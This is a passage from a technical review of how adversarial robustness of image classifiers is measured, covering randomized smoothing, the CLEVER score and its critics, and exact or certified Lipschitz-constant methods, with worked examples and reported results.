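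*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify. It tests CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with CROWN, which is fast but incomplete. The difference between accuracy under attack and CROWN's certified accuracy is the most a slower verifier could add. A weak attack makes the upper bound too high, so a large difference doesn't show that a better verifier would certify many more images.

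### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certified ℓ2 radii for networks of any size, but the radii apply to a smoothed classifier built from the network. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the original network gives the top class with probability p on these noisy copies, where p is more than half, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, stress that this guarantee doesn't apply to the original network.

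The one-input network shows why. It is correct between −1.2 and 2.0, so with σ = 1 it answers correctly on 86.2% of noisy copies of x = 0, which gives the smoothed classifier a radius of 1.09. If the network also made an error between 0.010 and 0.011, its minimal adversarial distance would fall from 1.2 to 0.01. The smoothed classifier's radius would still be about 1.09, because only 0.04% of the noisy copies would land in that interval. An attack on the original network therefore can't test the certificate, and the certificate isn't a lower bound on that network's distances.

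The radius also holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Instead, we estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100 copies agree, the limit is 0.933 and the radius is only 0.75. At this confidence level, the procedure may overstate p in up to one run in 1,000, and the radius it reports may then be too large.

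### Bounding an attack's error near the boundary

Brau and colleagues derive a lower bound another way, by bounding how far an attack distance can exceed the true one. For a classifier with two classes, their method computes the gradient at the input once and searches along that direction for the point where the score reaches zero. With more classes, one version does this for each wrong class and keeps the shortest distance. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. When the input is close to the boundary, its gradient points in nearly the same direction as that path, so the distance found is nearly minimal.

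Around a sufficiently regular boundary, there is a band within which the error has a proven limit. The band's width depends on the classifier's first and second derivatives, which describe how sharply the boundary bends. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the band.

On the one-input network, the band extends 1.0 from the boundary. From every correctly classified point within 1.0 of an error, the gradient leads to the nearest error. The original input is 1.2 from its nearest error, but the peak at −0.2 lies between them, so the gradient leads to the error at 2.0 instead. We can see that the guarantee doesn't apply here without knowing the true distance. The attack distance is an upper bound on the true distance, so a value below 1.0 would prove that the input was inside the band, but 2.0 doesn't.

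For real networks, the assumptions are harder to check. A ReLU network has no second derivative where a unit switches on or off, so the theory better suits networks with smooth activation functions. Brau and colleagues also estimate the band's width empirically, by comparing results with a slower global search. If the estimate is too large, the lower bound can be wrong. They tested their bounds with strong attacks and found no adversarial examples closer than the bounds allowed, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the bounds. The method is also least useful for the most robust inputs, since these lie farthest from the boundary.

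## Can the distance be estimated from sampled gradients?

Provable lower bounds on the minimal adversarial distance are often loose for large networks. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which uses gradients at random points near the input to estimate a lower bound on this distance. It needs no attack and can be computed for ImageNet classifiers. However, because the bound is only an estimate, it can exceed the true distance, and there is no way to tell from the score when it does.

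### The Lipschitz bound

CLEVER relies on a theorem that Hein and Andriushchenko proved in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Let g be the correct class's score minus the score of one wrong class, so that an error towards that class requires g to fall to zero. The gradient ∇g lists the slopes of g, one per pixel. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, these slopes add up to the total change in g:

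g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ) · δ dt

By Hölder's inequality, the size of ∇g · δ is at most the dual norm of ∇g times the norm of δ. Let L be the largest dual norm of ∇g at any point within a radius R of x. This is the local Lipschitz constant of g, the greatest rate at which g can change in that region. For every perturbation of size at most R, therefore,

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive until ‖δ‖ reaches g(x)/L, which gives the bound

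distance ≥ min(g(x)/L, R)

The cap at R is needed because g may be steeper outside the region. If there are several wrong classes, the smallest of their bounds applies. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance if there are no limits on pixel values.

In the one-input network, the score at x = 0 is 1.0. With R = 2, the steepest slope in the region is 1.1, on the left, so the bound is 1.0/1.1, or 0.909. This is valid but below the exact distance of 1.2, because it is calculated as if the score fell at the steepest rate from the start. Moving left actually raises the score from 1.0 to 1.1 before it falls.

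A small R limits what the bound can prove, but a large R may include steep slopes that don't matter, so Hein and Andriushchenko take the best result over all values of R. They prefer a local constant to a global one because an ideal robust classifier is almost flat within each class and steep between classes, and a global constant would reflect only the steep parts.

L is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper bounds on it for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. In their experiments, these bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds from global constants. They warn that the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers. Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks, which have no gradient where a unit switches on or off, and estimated L instead of calculating it.

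### How CLEVER estimates the constant

For one image and one wrong class, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation, and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms. Repeat with new points until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
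5. Divide g(x) by this estimate and cap the result at R.

For an untargeted score, the algorithm repeats these steps for every wrong class and returns the smallest result.

The reverse Weibull distribution has an upper endpoint a, a scale b and a shape c. The probability that a value is below y is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below a, and 1 for y at or above a.

No sampled norm can exceed L, so the largest one is usually too small, and dividing by too small a constant gives too large a radius. Fitting the distribution is meant to correct this bias. The fitted endpoint can't be lower than any of the observed maxima, so CLEVER is at least as cautious as using the largest sampled norm, but the endpoint can still be lower than L.

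Suppose we sample five random points between −2 and 2 in the one-input network. The steep side runs from −2 to −0.2, which is 45% of the range, so all five points miss it with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. In that case the largest sampled slope is 0.5 and the estimated bound is 2.0, well above the exact distance of 1.2. Fitting a distribution to the sampled slopes wouldn't help, because they all equal 0.5 and give no information about the steep side's slope of 1.1.

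With 1,024 points, it is practically impossible to miss the steep side of this network. But for an image, the steep region may be a tiny part of the ball. If it fills a millionth of the volume, there is about a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples miss it.

CLEVER also almost never samples the region where the nearest adversarial example lies, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. Weng and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 5. For an MNIST image, 99% of the samples in a ball of that radius are more than 4.97 from the image, while the attack distances in their MNIST experiments averaged between about 1 and 3.

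### What the extreme-value theorem assumes

The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which describes the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. If we can shift and rescale this maximum so that its distribution approaches a limit as n grows, and the limit isn't concentrated on a single value, the limit must be a Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull distribution. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull because it has a finite upper endpoint, as the gradient norm does.

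CLEVER's samples are independent by construction, but the theorem's other conditions are less certain to hold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists, and it describes behavior as n approaches infinity, while CLEVER uses n = 1,024. A finite endpoint rules out the Fréchet distribution but not the Gumbel, which can also arise from bounded data.

ReLU networks violate the condition on the limit. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. The same is true of deeper ReLU networks, since they also consist of finitely many linear pieces. When n is large enough, nearly every batch includes a point from the steepest piece, so the maximum becomes a constant. In practice, a large network has so many pieces that the sampled norms look continuous, and a reverse Weibull curve may fit them well, but this has to be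 shown by experiment.

Weng and colleagues tested the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level. The reverse Weibull distribution passed for 93.3% to 100% of the images, depending on the network, norm and target. This is weaker support than it seems, partly because they estimated the distribution's parameters from the same maxima they tested, which makes the test lenient. More importantly, the test compares the curve with the observed maxima, while CLEVER uses the curve's endpoint, which lies at or beyond the largest of them. Two curves can fit the maxima equally well and have different endpoints.

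### The original experiments

Weng and colleagues computed scores for 11 networks and compared them with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and BIM. They used 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, skipping misclassified images. These are the average ℓ2 results for a random target class and for the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score:

| Network | Attack, random | CLEVER, random | Attack, runner-up | CLEVER, runner-up |
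|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, seven layers | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| – with defensive distillation | 2.24 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| – with bounded ReLU | 1.92 | 2.57 | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| – with defensive distillation | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
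| – with bounded ReLU | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The attack columns are for Carlini–Wagner, and the last three networks are ImageNet classifiers. In most rows the score is below the attack distance, as a lower bound should be, and often fairly close to it. But in four of the 22 comparisons the average score is higher than the average attack distance. In those four, the attack found adversarial examples for at least some images within the radius that CLEVER had estimated to be safe. For the runner-up class on the small CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 2.3 times the average attack distance.

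CLEVER can also rank two networks wrongly, as it did when one of them used bounded ReLU, a defence that caps each unit's output. On MNIST, the defence roughly doubled the average score for random targets, from 1.23 to 2.57, while the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.01 to 1.92. A unit at its cap has a slope of zero, so many of the sampled points, most of them far from the image, probably had small gradients. This is a likelier explanation for the higher score than the one Weng and colleagues gave, that the defence worked.

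On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues also counted the images whose ℓ2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance. On Inception-v3, these were 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, 23% when it was random and 15% when it was the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. Because the attack can overestimate the minimal distance, the score may exceed that distance on more images than these. They found no such images in ℓ∞, but the scores there were so far below the attack distances that an error would rarely have shown. On ResNet-50 with a random target, the average score was 0.002 and the shorter of the two average attack distances was 0.012.

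Weng and colleagues describe most of the excesses on Inception-v3 as small. CLEVER also did much better than an older method that estimates L from the slopes between pairs of sampled points. On the seven-layer MNIST network, the older method's average score for random targets was 9.6, almost five times the attack distance. The slope between two distant points is an average, which hides any short steep section between them.

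Computing a score is slow. On one graphics processor, a batch of 1,024 samples took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet and 8.9 seconds on Inception-v3. At 500 batches, a single image and target would take 24 minutes on MobileNet and 74 minutes on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500. This shows that the estimate is stable, but it could still be wrong if every run misses the same steep region.

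### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER fails for the same reason that many attacks do. His example takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and first passes each input through a staircase function, which rounds it up to one of c levels per unit:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

With c = 255, the staircase barely alters an 8-bit image, so the network remains as vulnerable as before. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random sample has zero chance of landing on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, as it would be for a constant network, and the CLEVER score rises to the cap.

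Goodfellow replaces each jump in the function with a short, steep ramp, because a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant and one could object that the theorem doesn't apply to it. The ramps make the constant finite. As they get narrower, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on a ramp approaches zero.

The one-input network shows how much the score and the bound can then differ. Suppose we round its input with steps 0.01 wide, and each ramp fills a millionth of a step. The nearest error is still about 1.2 away. The true Lipschitz constant is about 1.1 million, so the valid bound is less than a millionth, which is too small to be useful. In about 60% of runs, all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples would miss the ramps, and the score would be 2, the radius of the region, which is more than the true distance.

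Goodfellow adds that finite precision causes a similar problem unintentionally. Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so every nonconstant function they compute changes in small jumps. A sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at both ends, can saturate until its gradient rounds to zero. The CLEVER score doesn't show when this has happened, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

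### The reply and two extensions

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input, and who can therefore see the staircase and use BPDA to get a usable gradient. The paper also points out that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities, and that its many random samples are likely to fall outside a small masked region around the image.

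They tested BPDA on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations: reducing each colour channel to 3 bits and JPEG compression. Over 100 images, both transformations lowered the average ℓ2 score, by 19% to 28% depending on the transformation and target. Neither transformation therefore raised the estimated robustness, which answers the objection from the staircase example as long as the user knows the staircase is there.

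Even with BPDA, the CLEVER score isn't a lower bound, because CLEVER measures the slopes of the network behind the transformation and ignores the jumps in the transformation itself. When the 3-bit reduction sets the five lowest bits to zero, a pixel at level 31 becomes 0 and a pixel at level 32 stays at 32. An attacker who raises a pixel from 31 to 32 changes the network's input by 32 levels. The real minimal distance can therefore be shorter than the slopes suggest. Weng and colleagues report no separate attack distances for the transformed networks, so the experiment can't show whether the new scores were valid.

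The reply's other arguments leave much of the objection unanswered. Using logits doesn't fix saturated units inside the network. The reply also links Goodfellow's concern about numerical precision to attackers who estimate gradients from changes in the output, but ordinary backpropagation through a staircase function also gives a zero gradient. The reply offers no way to detect a failure that the user hasn't anticipated.

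The second extension uses curvature. If g is twice differentiable, then

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖²

where b is the dual norm of the gradient at the image itself and a is the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives within the region. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the radius

(−b + √(b² + 2a · g(x))) ÷ a

again capped at R. Suppose that g(x) = 1, b = 0.5 and a = 1. The second-order radius is then 1.0. If the slope really does increase by 1 for each unit of distance, the best first-order radius is only 0.78, because that bound applies the steepest slope to the whole path.

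b is easy to compute exactly, but CLEVER still has to estimate a from random samples, so it can fail in the same ways. The formula also doesn't apply to ReLU networks. In the one-input network, every sampled second derivative would be zero, and the bound would be 2.0, the same incorrect value that the linear formula gives.

Weng and colleagues compared the first- and second-order scores on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with smooth tanh units. The average second-order score was slightly higher for runner-up targets (0.026 against 0.024) but lower for random targets (0.036 against 0.049) and the least likely class (0.051 against 0.057). All the averages were well below the corresponding Carlini–Wagner distances of 0.101, 0.264 and 0.310. The second-order version sometimes improves on a first-order score that is too low, but it doesn't address scores that are too high.

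### A test in 2024

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested CLEVER on a wider range of training methods. They used three CIFAR-10 networks of similar architecture. One had standard training, one was trained on images with added random noise and other random changes (they call this network robust), and one had adversarial training.

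For the upper bound, they repeated single steps of PGD and stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. They also ran a second attack suited to each norm and kept the shorter distance. The longest distance found for any image became CLEVER's sampling radius. They then counted the correctly classified images, out of 500, whose score exceeded their attack distance. These are the ℓ2 results:

| Network | Samples per batch × batches | Average score | Share of false bounds | Hours |
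|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 × 5 | 0.117 | 37.3% | 0.25 |
| Standard | 20 × 10 | 0.100 | 26.3% | 0.44 |
| Standard | 100 × 50 | 0.099 | 20.3% | 1.9 |
| Standard | 1,024 × 500 | 0.090 | 15.3% | 18.6 |
| Robust | 5 × 5 | 0.303 | 36.4% | 0.22 |
| Robust | 20 × 10 | 0.217 | 25.8% | 0.70 |
| Robust | 100 × 50 | 0.174 | 18.5% | 3.2 |
| Robust | 1,024 × 500 | 0.161 | 17.5% | 32.5 |
| Adversarial | 1,024 × 500 | 0.402 | 13.9% | 31.3 |

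More samples lower the score and the share of false bounds, but with diminishing returns. On the robust network, going from 5,000 samples to 512,000 lowered the share of false bounds by only one percentage point. The 14% to 17% of bounds found to be false with full sampling is a minimum, since a stronger attack could expose more.

In ℓ∞, 54% of the scores on the robust network were false even with full sampling. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training with random noise makes a network smooth at randomly chosen points, the only points CLEVER examines, without making it equally smooth in the worst direction. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the lower rate of false scores on the standard network, about 15% in ℓ∞.

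A score can also be too low to be informative. In ℓ1 on the standard network, the average score was 0.18, while the average attack distance was 3.66, and many images had a score of zero. In ℓ2 on the robust network, most of the scores that weren't false were close to zero.

CLEVER did rank the three networks correctly in ℓ2, with average scores of 0.090, 0.161 and 0.402 and average attack distances of 0.146, 0.305 and 1.778. It may therefore have some use for rough comparisons between similar networks, although the bounded-ReLU result on MNIST shows that a defence can raise the score without raising the distance. Siedel and colleagues used the ART library's implementation of CLEVER, so differences from the original code may account for part of the failure rate.

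One proposal is to sample within each image's own attack distance instead of using one radius for all images. This would put the samples where they matter more, but it would also cap each score at the attack distance. The count of false bounds would then be zero by construction, and a separate attack would be needed to find any errors.

### Computing the constant with a guarantee

A true lower bound on the distance requires an upper bound on L. Szegedy and colleagues obtained one by multiplying the norms of all the layers' weight matrices. This bound is valid everywhere but very loose. On the MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, it gives an average certified ℓ∞ radius of about 0.00001.

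Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues developed alongside Fast-Lin, bounds the gradient within a region instead. It uses Fast-Lin's linear relaxation to find which units are always on, always off or uncertain. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope for each pixel is a sum with one term for each unit that is on. Fast-Lip starts with the terms for units that are always on, then adds all the positive uncertain terms to get the highest possible slope and all the negative ones to get the lowest. For each pixel, it takes the larger of the two in absolute value, then computes the dual norm of these values. Deeper networks repeat the calculation layer by layer.

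In the one-input network, the uncertain terms are −0.5 and 1.1, so the slope must lie between those values, and Fast-Lip finds the exact constant. Fast-Lip overestimates L when uncertain terms have the same sign but can't occur together. For example, the score 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals 1 − x, so its slope is −1 everywhere and the distance from x = 0 is 1. Fast-Lip adds the −1 contributions from both units, which doubles the constant and halves the certified radius to 0.5.

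The average ℓ∞ results on MNIST networks, with random targets, show how much the guarantee costs:

| Network | Fast-Lip | CLEVER | Exact distance | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0270 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 | 0.0142 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0251 | 0.0708 | – | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0124 | 0.0717 | – | 0.148 |
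| 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0793 | – | 0.130 |

On the two small networks, CLEVER's average was about 45% below the exact distance, closer than any of the certified bounds, though some individual scores may still have been above the exact distance. As the larger networks got deeper, Fast-Lip's radius shrank to about a tenth of its original size, while CLEVER's score barely changed. Fast-Lip was usually weaker than Fast-Lin, except in ℓ1 on the two-layer networks. On the two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, Fast-Lip certified an average ℓ1 radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin.

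Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute L exactly for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. Their method, LipMIP, uses mixed-integer programming, as exact distance calculations do, with an on-or-off variable for each ReLU. A ReLU passes a gradient back only when it is on, so the same variables also describe backpropagation, and the solver can maximise the norm of the gradient over the whole region. If the solver stops early, its current upper bound on L is still valid and gives a smaller but correct radius.

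Jordan and Dimakis had to deal with the fact that automatic differentiation can return a wrong slope. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1. At x = 0, however, PyTorch treats the slope of each ReLU as 0 and returns 2. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost no ReLU network can produce such errors. The exceptions are a set of weights that has probability zero when weights are drawn at random from any continuous distribution.

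LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect it to work on very large image classifiers. They also prove that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can be guaranteed to approximate L in these norms to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant gives only the Lipschitz bound, which is 0.909 in the one-input network, where the minimal distance is 1.2. When LipMIP can finish, a similar solver may be able to compute the minimal distance directly, so LipMIP is more useful here as a reference for estimators such as CLEVER. Comparing an estimate with the exact distance gives only the total gap. LipMIP could show how much of that gap comes from sampling and how much from the Lipschitz bound itself.

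Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, offers a compromise. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compute an upper bound on L and adds a test that can confirm the bound is exact. These programs are too slow for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the researchers first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also computes guaranteed upper bounds. On two MNIST networks, one trained normally and one trained with a penalty on steep gradients, its estimates of L tracked how often attacks succeeded.

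CLEVER still appears in recent work. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as the extreme-value approach to estimating L. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) mentions it among efforts to find tighter upper bounds on the local constant, but CLEVER's estimate can be lower than the constant, so it isn't an upper bound.

Other researchers replace the single constant with a modulus of continuity, which gives the largest change in the output for each size of input change. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) estimates the modulus from samples, and *Beyond Lipschitz* (2026) takes a data-driven approach. In principle, using the modulus can remove the slack in the Lipschitz bound. In the one-input network, the largest change from x = 0 first reaches 1.0 at a radius of 1.2, which is the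 exact distance. But sampling can miss the largest change, just as it can miss the steepest slope.

A designer can also avoid the estimation problem by building a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of such work, notes that each certificate then takes only one forward pass. Standard feed-forward networks, except those with attention layers, all have a finite constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Even when the constant is known, the certified radii are useful only if the margins are large relative to it. As with certified training, the guarantee applies to the specially built network and gives no information about the distances of an existing one.
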